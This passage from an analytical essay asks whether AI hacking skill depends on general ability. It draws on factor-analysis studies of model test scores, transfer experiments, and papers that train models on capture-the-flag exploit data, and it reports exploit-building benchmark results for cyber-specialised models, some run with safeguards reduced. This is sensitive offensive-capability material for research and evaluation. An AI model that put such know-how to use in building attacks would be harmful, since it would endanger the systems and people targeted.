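But hacking and programming have much more in common than proteins and laundry do, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. Their argument also conflicts with Beren's view that current models have a great deal of unused capacity. If Beren is right, learning to hack need not crowd out anything else, and a developer might have to pay to train hacking separately but still have no reason to put it in a separate model.

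### A shared core with skills on top

Between the deep and contingent views is a middle position, on which models have a core of ability that many tasks draw on, and developers add particular skills through further training. As a rough formula, a model's score on a skill is

score = a × G + S

where G is the strength of the core, a is how much the skill draws on it, and S is what the model gained from training on that skill in particular. On the deep view, S is close to zero for every skill. On the contingent view, a is close to zero, and scores rise together because developers keep raising every S. On the middle view, both terms matter. Suppose two models have a core of 50 and hacking draws on it at a rate of 0.8. Both start with 40 points. If one developer adds hacking exercises worth another 30, its model reaches 70 without being any better at other things.

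Beren's account belongs here rather than at the contingent extreme. Beren attributes broad gains to the initial training and treats programming skill as a precondition for learning to hack. Beren also mentions that training on logic puzzles before olympiad mathematics gives "surprisingly strong transfer". The formula is too simple in one respect, because S would depend on G. A strong programmer would learn a great deal from hacking exercises that would teach a weak one almost nothing.

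The middle view leaves open what the core contains. If the core is mostly skill with software, a model could become an excellent attacker while knowing very little about cities or companies. If it is a broad understanding gained from reading most of the web, any model ready to learn hacking will already know a lot about the world.

### Where the views part

The views lead to different expectations about four kinds of evidence.

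| Evidence | Deep view | Contingent view | Middle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores across many models | Cyber scores follow general scores, whatever the developer trained for | They rise together only where developers pay for both | They rise together loosely, with spikes where a developer trained for hacking |
| Training on other tasks | Improves hacking, even when the tasks are unlike it | Does nothing for hacking | Helps if the task is close to hacking, as programming is |
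| Removing cyber skill | Damages general ability | Leaves other abilities intact | Damages programming more than distant skills |
| Lopsided models and divided attacks | No strong attacker is weak in general, and narrow tools need a generally able model to direct them | Any mix of strengths is possible, and narrow tools can be enough | Strong attackers can have large gaps above some minimum, and narrow tools can do many of the steps |

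Ordinary benchmark scores are the least useful of these, because they should rise together under all three views. Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual that no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it still follow general ability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

Removal tests are harder to interpret than the table implies. Skills that need separate training can still be entangled inside the network, so a failed removal would not refute the contingent view of how models acquire them.

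The deep view is the easiest to refute, since one strong attacker with poor general ability would be enough. But almost any result will fit the middle view if its supporters can decide afterwards how much of a skill came from the core, so they need to say in advance which tasks share the core and how much of it an attacker needs.

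## What correlations between test scores can show

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He attributed this to a single general ability, which psychologists call *g*. Researchers have since applied his methods to language models' test scores, which are also correlated, often more strongly than people's. If one ability produces this pattern, and hacking depends on that ability, then models that are good at hacking but have poor general ability should be very rare. But other causes can produce the same pattern, and we often can't tell from the scores alone which cause is responsible.

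### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if the scores rise together perfectly, and about 0 if one set doesn't help predict the other.

Principal component analysis summarises the correlations among many tests. Suppose 100 models have taken five tests. The analyst first rescales the scores so that every test has the same average and the same variation, then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component would account for about a fifth of the variation if the five tests were unrelated, while the first would account for all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

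When k tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value r, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Five tests that correlate at 0.5, for example, give a share of 60%.

Whenever all the correlations are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight. It then looks like a general ability, whatever caused the correlations, so we learn little from finding it. We learn more from its size and from any pattern that remains in the scores after we remove it.

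Factor analysis, the method Spearman developed, separates the variation that a test shares with other tests from the variation peculiar to that test, and models only the shared part. A test's "loading" on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is a statistical pattern, a first component that typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. Psychological g would be a real mental capacity that causes this pattern. The deep view holds that one underlying ability governs all of a model's skills. This is a claim about causes, so a large first component is not enough to establish it.

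### How many factors do models have?

Early studies of language models disagreed on the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) examined models from around GPT-3's generation and found three moderately correlated factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). With few models to analyse, the statistical fit was poor. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) used public leaderboards, the larger of which covered far more models than the first study, and found one dominant factor. To check whether this factor depended on the choice of tests, Ilić repeatedly computed it from two non-overlapping sets of ten tests. Models' positions on the two versions correlated at 0.99 on average.

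Later studies disagree on the number of factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, including document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Epoch AI and Krakauer each used principal component analysis and found one large component, but the two components differed greatly in size.

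| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | One factor, with 85% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors, with at least 85% together |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, with 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component, with about half |
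| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, with 90% |

The choice of tests accounts for some of the disagreement. Ilić kept only the tests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, just above the level of guessing. Of the 22 that remained, 19 were sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Sections of one exam in one format will correlate. Burnell and colleagues used 27 tasks, including four that measured only language modelling, and these four formed a separate factor.

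Correlations between test scores also depend on the range of models tested. Ilić's sample included networks with 1 million to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). When test-takers differ that much in overall strength, the strongest beat the weakest at nearly everything. Similarly, spelling and sprinting ability would correlate well among children aged four to fourteen, but much less among children in a single school year.

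Analysts also have to decide when to stop adding factors. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to account for 85% of the variation, among other criteria. Ilić's single factor accounted for 85.4%, so Ilić could have stopped at one under the same threshold.

Finally, analysts can rotate a solution, which means describing the same scores along different axes. A model that scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in writing can be described by those two scores, or by an average of 70 and a 20-point lean towards mathematics. Both descriptions contain the same information, but only the second includes a general level. Maimon and colleagues treat their skills as uncorrelated and favour rotations that tie each factor to a few tests. Ilić warns that uncorrelated rotations of this kind make it mathematically impossible for a general factor to appear. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is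 the one correct number of skills.

One factor and eight factors can therefore both describe similar data well, and we can't infer from either count how many separate abilities a model has.

### What the general factor leaves out

If a developer trains its models for a particular kind of work, their scores should differ from what their general level predicts. Epoch AI found a small second component that fits this, although it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced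 mathematics.

Burnell and colleagues found a similar hint in older models. Models given extra training to follow instructions scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). Training that improves one skill may therefore damage another. But the 29 models differed in many other ways that could also explain the result.

Scores on unusual tests can be almost unrelated to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a small group of models visual puzzles in which they had to complete a pattern of shapes. Scores on these puzzles were nearly uncorrelated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, while the models' combined score on all the cognitive tests in the study correlated with that average at 0.86. A general factor computed from popular benchmarks may therefore describe what those benchmarks have in common better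 than it describes everything a model can do.

Krakauer removed the first component from the scores on five tests and examined the correlations that remained. Two pairs of tests were still positively correlated: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming exercises (0.53). Most correlations between tests from different pairs were strongly negative, down to −0.80 for arithmetic and graduate-level science. Krakauer reads this as a trade-off, in which models become better at one kind of task at the expense of the other.

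The negative correlations are weaker evidence for a trade-off than they appear. All five tests have almost the same weight in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its average on some tests must then be below it on others. With five tests, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs are more informative, because the arithmetic does not determine which tests are paired. But the second component accounted for only 7% of the variation, and a comparison with randomly shuffled data did not support retaining it.

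Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise, after all had followed the same approach of using larger networks and more data.

That may be right, but average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When scores bunch near the top of a test, the real differences between models shrink and chance accounts for more of the remaining variation. This lowers correlations even if no model has specialised. Seven models per period is also a very small sample.

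### How independent skills can imitate a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson spent much of his career arguing that Spearman's correlations could arise without a general ability, starting with dice experiments in 1916. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) recounts the dispute and explains the later version of Thomson's model, which applies as easily to AI systems as to people.

Suppose a system can have any of a very large number, N, of small, independent skills. Its strength in one skill does not predict its strength in another. Each test uses a random subset of these skills, and a system's score is the sum of its strengths in that subset.

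1. Test 1 draws on a share p₁ of the skills and test 2 on a share p₂. They therefore use p₁N and p₂N skills.
2. Because the draws are random, the tests have about p₁ × p₂ × N skills in common.
3. The variance of each score is proportional to the number of skills behind it, and the covariance of the two scores is proportional to the number of skills they share. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so

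r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁ × p₂)

If both tests use 73% of the skills, they correlate at 0.73. Epoch AI reports the same median across 17 benchmarks, using rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores. Correlations between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, were nearly as high as those within a category.

Now suppose all 17 tests draw on 73% of the skills. By the earlier formula, the first component accounts for

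(1 + 16 × 0.73) / 17 ≈ 75%

of the variation. Haznitrama and colleagues' single factor accounted for the same share of a different set of scores. Yet this imaginary system has no general ability at all, only independent skills that many tests happen to use.

Spearman's criterion was stricter than positive correlations. If a single factor explains the correlations among any four tests, the correlation of test 1 with test 3 multiplied by that of test 2 with test 4 should equal the correlation of test 1 with test 4 multiplied by that of test 2 with test 3. Thomson's model also meets this criterion. For example, if the four tests use shares of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, both products are about 0.30.

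*Measuring mental capacity* therefore finds that the two models can't be distinguished statistically, although they explain how the brain works in very different ways. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests looking beyond correlations. If a few factors produce the scores on many tests, systems' expected scores must lie on a flat surface with only as many dimensions as there are factors. Thomson's model seems to impose no such limit when there are more skills than tests. But real scores contain noise, which would make the surface hard to detect.

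Tredoux sides with Spearman. Thomson's skills must be able to help on any test, which in Tredoux's view makes them general ability divided into parts. Thomson's formula partly supports this reading, since √p plays the same role in it as a test's loading on g. Tredoux also objects that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so something has to organise the work. In a long cyber operation, for example, a system might have every small skill the attack requires and still fail because it cannot put them in order.

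But in Thomson's model, a system can have some of these skills without the rest, even if we call them all "general ability". Suppose hacking draws on 73% of the skills and recognising a fictional company depends entirely on the other 27%. A system could then be superb at hacking but hopeless at recognising fictional companies, even though scores on most tests rose and fell together.

Training hacking alone would still be difficult in this example, because tasks can share small skills even when those skills are independent of each other. If a developer raised every skill that hacking uses by the same amount, any other test that used 73% of the skills would include about 73% of the improved ones, so its score would rise by about 73% as much as the hacking score. On the contingent view, by contrast, each ability needs its own unrelated work.

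Real tasks presumably don't draw on skills at random. Hacking must share more skills with programming than with geography, so improvements would spread unevenly across tests, and tests that share many skills would form clusters within the general pattern of correlations.

### Newer models and larger models

Skills can also correlate because all of them improve over time. If developers trained hacking and chemistry by completely separate means but improved both every year, a model from 2026 would beat a model from 2022 at both, and a study that included models from both years would find a strong correlation. Among models released in the same month, however, hacking scores might not predict chemistry scores. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. One of the benchmarks it compares covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart in time will rank in much the same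 order on almost any test.

In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47% of the variation in school arithmetic scores and 72% of the variation in graduate-level science scores. If the two sets of scores were related only because both improved over time, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each test's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. A model that was good for its date has a positive number, even if later models beat it easily. All ten correlations among the five tests remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The shared trend therefore explains only part of the general factor in this sample.

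However, this correction doesn't remove differences between models released at the same time. One developer may have spent far more than another, which could raise all of its model's scores. Krakauer also cites a later study by Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores among 591 models. They concluded that benchmarks measure achievement, meaning what a model has acquired, and that this shouldn't be called "intelligence".

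Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, focuses on network size. Larger networks tend to do better on most tests, but ordinary factor analysis does not account for size, so the effect of size can look like an ability. Kearns built a model in which size affects several capabilities, and those capabilities affect the scores, with some measurement error. When Kearns fitted this model to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor found by the ordinary method did not appear. Kearns thinks that factor was mostly a stand-in for size. The new model also did better on measures of fit that penalise needless complexity.

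If Kearns is right, hacking ability and legal knowledge may be correlated only because larger networks learn more of both. That would give us no reason to think an attacker needs to know any law. A developer could perhaps devote all of a large network's capacity to hacking, and the usual correlation would then not hold.

Model size probably isn't the whole explanation. In Ilić's sample, it correlated with the general factor at 0.48, which leaves about three-quarters of the factor's variation unexplained (0.48² is 0.23). The link may be stronger than that, because scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time size doubles, and a correlation with raw size captures that pattern poorly. Burnell and colleagues used the logarithm of size, which turns each doubling into an equal step, and found correlations of 0.49 to 0.70 with their three factors.

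### Cyber scores and general scores

Most of these studies provide little evidence about hacking. Neither Krakauer's five tests nor the 27 tasks that Burnell and colleagues used required a model to break into a computer system. Ilić included MMLU's computer security section, which loaded on the general factor at 0.96, the same as clinical knowledge and international law. Exam knowledge of computer security therefore seems to depend on general ability as much as knowledge of other subjects does. But answering questions about security is very different from carrying out an attack.

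To compare practical cyber skill with general ability, researchers need a common scale for models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It gives every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D, and predicts

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α is a number for each benchmark that sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α of 2, GPT-5 should therefore score 50% and GPT-4 about 11%.

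Ho and colleagues chose the values that best fit 1,324 known scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because many models share some benchmarks, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI has since extended the index to 41 benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Because the ECI assumes that one number can describe a model, its existence is not evidence of a general ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not really true. The index's prediction errors are more useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a benchmark of software repairs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic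 and Google trained their models for different things.

Epoch AI adapted the method to cyber benchmarks to produce its Cyber-ECI, the source of the earlier estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. On the same index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview's lead was probably larger, but its interval of 3 to 13 months overlaps with GPT-5.5's, so these figures alone do not establish that.

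The gap in scores between the two models depends heavily on which tests one uses. Some people had thought the models were about equal, which Epoch AI attributes partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Much of Mythos Preview's measured lead comes from harder tests, including newer ones in which a model must exploit flaws in browsers and operating systems.

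The Cyber-ECI also treats cyber skill as one dimension. Only one of its benchmarks focuses on defence, and most of the others measure exploit building, so a high score is not evidence of equal skill at every stage of an attack. Developers also tested their models in different ways. On its simulated networks, OpenAI counts a success if any of 16 attempts succeeds, whereas most of the other benchmarks give the success rate for a single attempt.

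Mythos Preview's general ability was also ahead of trend, by Anthropic's measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model uses a private version of the ECI that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after a chosen date. The later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date chosen.

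The size of the acceleration is very uncertain because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic also says that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could have made the model's strengths look more or less important. If the internal benchmarks include cyber tests, part of the "general" increase could be an increase in cyber skill.

Anthropic's ratios can be roughly converted into months, the unit Epoch AI uses. A trend that runs at s times its old speed for t months ends up (s − 1) × t months ahead. If the faster period had lasted four months, a ratio of 1.86 would put general ability about 3.4 months ahead of the old trend, and a ratio of 4.3 about 13 months ahead. The four months are only an illustration, and Anthropic's trend covers its own models while Epoch AI's includes other developers' models. Even so, a general lead of seven months,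 equal to the cyber lead, is well within the uncertainty, as is a general lead half that size.

If the two leads did match, we would not need special training in hacking to explain Mythos Preview's cyber skill. A match would fit Anthropic's account, in which the skill followed from general improvements, but it would also fit the possibility that the developer improved its training for many skills at once, including hacking.

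If a model's hacking skill jumped while its other abilities stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the pure deep view. The most likely cause would be training aimed at hacking or something very close to it. But the model would still have the general ability it had before, so the jump would show that a developer can add hacking skill on top of general ability, but would leave open whether hacking skill can exist without it.

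A better test would use many models from many developers. Researchers could predict each model's cyber score from its general score, computed without any cyber benchmarks, and measure the errors. If the errors were small, general ability would be a good warning sign of attack skill, at least for models trained in the usual ways. It would be a poor one if the errors were large and correlated with developers' spending on cyber training. Even very small errors would not show that general ability causes hacking skill. Testing that requires training a model on other tasks and measuring whether its hacking improves.

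## Whether training on one task improves another

A transfer experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenter changes only the training and measures what else changes. Network size, release date and the developer's budget can make scores rise together, but they stay the same in the experiment.

The ideal experiment for hacking would start with four identical copies of a base model, which has had only its initial training on text. Three copies would each practise one subject (hacking, ordinary programming or everyday common sense), using the same amount of computing power. The fourth would get practice with no useful content, to show how much any training at all raises scores. All four would then take the same tests in all three subjects. If programming practice raised hacking scores and common-sense practice did not, hacking would be closer to programming than to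 common sense. No published study seems to have run the whole experiment, but several have run parts of it.

"Closer" can have a fairly precise meaning here. Training changes a network's weights, or parameters, in small steps. After one small step of training on task A, the error on task B changes by roughly

change in error on B ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

where η is the size of the step, and g_A and g_B are lists with one entry per weight, recording how the error on each task responds to that weight. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If both tasks need similar changes to the same weights, the sum is positive and B improves. If their needs are unrelated, the sum is near zero, and if they conflict, it is negative and B gets worse. Two tasks can therefore be close without looking alike.

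### Mathematics practice and other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B-Base solely on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and another with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. A larger model wrote these solutions, and the team kept only those that reached the right answer.

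| Test (scores in %) | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Common sense | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

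Both copies became much better at mathematics. Only the copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved at programming, by 11 points, and at common sense, by 6. The deep view predicts this kind of result, since the practice problems were all mathematical.

Huan and colleagues also measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. By this measure, about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning carried over to other reasoning tests, and 29% to tests that need little reasoning. But each figure depends heavily on one test with a low starting score, which makes the relative gain very large. The first figure would be only about 15% without the planning test, and the second about 5% without a conversation test that started at 10%. The gains on these two tests probably reflect, in part, the model learning to give its answers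 in the expected form.

### Why imitation and reinforcement learning transfer differently

Imitation raises the probability of everything in the teacher's solution, including the teacher's habits of phrasing. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model wrote itself. In the version Huan and colleagues used, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. After rescaling, these differences determine how strongly training raises or lowers each answer's probability. The model could already produce all of these answers, so the training mostly changes how often it produces each kind.

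The difference shows in what the trained models write. Huan and colleagues counted the units of text whose ranking differed from the base model's. On a short word puzzle, there were 15 after reinforcement learning and 390 after imitation. On a request for a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. The imitation-trained model's changed words in the email included many instances of "Wait", which suggests that it had learned to deliberate over an email as it would over a mathematics problem.

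The fall in the common-sense score from 67.7% to 38.2% does not necessarily mean that the imitation copy lost its common sense. Another copy, which imitated solutions to the same problems written without the long deliberation, scored 66.1% on the same test. The teacher's style therefore seems to account for most of the drop. This is a failure of performance more than of competence, so it should not count as a dissociation between mathematics and common sense.

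Learning the required answer format can also look like transfer between tasks. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then took a standard mathematics test. It scored 13% before training, 55% after imitation learning and 65% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the low first score largely to the base model not putting its answers in the required template, which it learned to do during imitation learning. The 10-point gain after reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to reflect transfer than the earlier 42-point gain.

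### Which skills travel

Finding out whether mathematics is unusual requires studying practice in other domains too. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore compared six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using a collection of exercises called GURU. For each domain, they trained a separate copy of a base model on 3,000 exercises, then tested that copy on all six domains. The patterns were similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

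Models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science after practice in other domains, but improved little at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" unless they practised those tasks directly. In simulation tasks, a model predicts what a piece of code will output, or what input it received, without running it. Practice at writing programs did little for simulation, although it looks very close to programming. An attacker needs the same skill to work out how a program will respond to a hostile input.

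Another example is the zebra puzzle, where the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains scored 39.4 out of 100 on these puzzles. Three other models with the same base, whose developers had focused on mathematics or science, scored 1.0 or less. If practising mathematics improves a general reasoning ability, the improvement was not enough for these puzzles.

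Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the initial training. The web is full of mathematics, science and code, so a base model may already have latent skills in these subjects that almost any practice can draw out, whereas it has to learn skills that are rare on the web. They also cite earlier experiments in which random or even wrong rewards improved mathematics scores, particularly in Qwen models, the family that both they and Huan and colleagues used.

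*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained base models by reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies. This improved their mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Chat and mathematics don't obviously share much skill, so it is more likely that the models could already do a good deal of mathematics and that the training made them more reliable at it. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Rewards for checkable answers improved open-ended replies only up to a point.

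For one small training step, the earlier formula gives the same result whichever task the model practises, so transfer should be equal in both directions. Over a long course of training, the weights move and the sensitivities change, and transfer is no longer equal. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that mathematics training after science training left the science score 12.9 points lower than science training alone. When mathematics came first, the science score was 2.5 points higher. Training in one domain can therefore help or harm another depending on the order. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that how far gains spread to other domains varied sharply with the training domain. Using this to choose what a model should practise next worked better than random choice in all six domains tested.

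The effect of training on other tasks also depends on difficulty. In the GURU experiments, training in other domains helped much more on easier mathematics and programming tests than on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues also compared training on a full range of mathematics problems with training on mostly hard ones. The hard set raised scores by 5.9 points on a demanding mathematics competition but lowered them by 9.2 points on a basic programming test.

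The web has many published solutions to hacking exercises, so a base model probably has some latent hacking skill, and these results suggest that practice in programming or mathematics might draw it out. That would fit Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview's cyber skill followed from general improvements. But building a working exploit for a modern browser is a hard task, and practice in other domains has helped least with hard tasks.

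### Training models to hack

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, trained open models directly on hacking exercises without any computers for the models to attack. They collected 6,188 write-ups in which contestants explained how they had solved capture-the-flag exercises. One copy of the language model DeepSeek-V3 acted as the contestant. A second copy, which could see the write-up, acted as the computer, making up plausible responses to each command and giving hints when the first got stuck. The team kept the 9,464 runs that ended with the correct flag and trained other models to imitate them.

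In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same team set up 658 exercises as running software in isolated containers, had two general models attempt them, and kept 486 successful runs as training examples. The table shows the share of 323 test exercises that the trained models solved.

| Size of model (parameters) | Before | After 9,464 invented examples | After 486 examples from running software |
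|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

With the larger set of examples, the smallest model overtook the untrained model four times its size. Practice at hacking can evidently make up for much general strength, at least at this level. In the formula for the middle view, score = a × G + S, this practice added roughly 9 to 11 points of S at every size. With the smaller set, the largest model gained 9.9 points and the other two gained 5.6 each, which is some evidence that stronger models learn more from the same practice. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model without this training, solved 37.2%, so general strength still mattered a lot.

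Neither paper's main results include tests outside cybersecurity, so we don't know whether the models' programming or common sense improved, stayed the same or got worse. Both papers also relied on imitation, which had side effects in the mathematics experiment. It is hard to believe that 486 examples of hacking made a model better at everything, and if they didn't, the pure deep view is wrong. Confirming this would require testing the models outside cybersecurity.

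Finding flaws by reading code may be harder to teach to small models. In *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025), specialised training raised most models' accuracy at detecting flaws from about 50% to about 60%. If half the code samples were flawed, guessing would have scored 50%.

### From programming to hacking

Zhuo and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether programming skill transfers to hacking. They tested two models, both called SWE-agent-LM, that other researchers had trained to repair faults in real software projects. The model with 7 billion parameters solved none of the hacking exercises. The one with 32 billion solved 12.7%, while an ordinary model of the same size and family solved 23.2%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills needed for debugging and completing code do not transfer to hacking.

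That conclusion is too strong. They examined the smaller model's attempts and found that it was failing to follow basic instructions, which is weak evidence about its knowledge of software. They then gave all of the models the same hacking practice. The smaller repair model rose to 16.7%, against 16.8% for its ordinary counterpart. The larger one rose to 26.3%, against 27.9%, a difference of about five exercises. The training in software repair had therefore not destroyed whatever hacking depends on.

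Practice in repairing software had not given the models a head start either. If it teaches much of what hacking requires, they should have finished ahead of the ordinary models. Perhaps it doesn't, or perhaps the ordinary models were already good enough at coding that more practice didn't help with exercises at this level. Training by reinforcement learning might give a different result, since it carried over better in mathematics.

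The models being compared may also have differed before the training in software repair. The repair models started from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a version of Qwen for programming. *Cyber-Zero* labels the ordinary models Qwen2.5-Instruct, the general version, but the later paper by Zhuo and colleagues lists the same scores under Qwen2.5-Coder. If the later label is correct, the comparison is between the same model before and after repair training.

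### A general model and its cyber version

The open models in these experiments are far weaker than the best commercial ones. Among commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general model, can be roughly compared with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved security professionals. The first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber provides little evidence about skill. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the preview mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

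The full version scored higher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, the score rose from 81.8% to 85.6%. On a test of long searches for vulnerabilities, it rose from 63.1% to 69.8%. The largest gain was on ExploitGym, from 25.95% to 39.5%. In that test, a model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

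The ExploitGym gain may be more impressive than it looks. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the required kind of exploit. If the true maximum is 65%, the score rose from about 40% of what is possible to about 61%. Epoch AI also suspects that CyberGym scores are close to their real ceiling, which would limit any gain there. But the full cyber version, like the preview, refuses less than GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 declined some of the test tasks, part of the ExploitGym gain reflects greater willingness rather than new skill.

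Analytics Insight's *GPT 5.5 Cyber Debuts with Better Security Benchmark Results, Greater Defense Potential* reports that the cyber version keeps GPT-5.5's general intelligence, but gives no scores. If that is right, a developer can add cyber skill without reducing general intelligence. The added skill may still depend on general intelligence, which the cyber version had from the start.

New general models have brought larger gains than this specialised training. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. On ExploitBench, a separate test of exploit building, OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, with production safeguards off. We don't know whether the newer models practised more hacking than the older ones, and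 Beren suspects that Mythos Preview did. If we knew that they hadn't, these comparisons would be excellent evidence of transfer.

### General models that design proteins

Biology offers a similar case. In August 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a custom model it had trained on protein data. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that by November 2026 its general GPT-6 models could design new proteins, which specialised models had previously done, with only reasoning and ordinary programming tools.

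In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five targets, some linked to cancer. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed amino acid sequences that should fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested attached to their targets. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, reported higher success rates, though these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates before testing.

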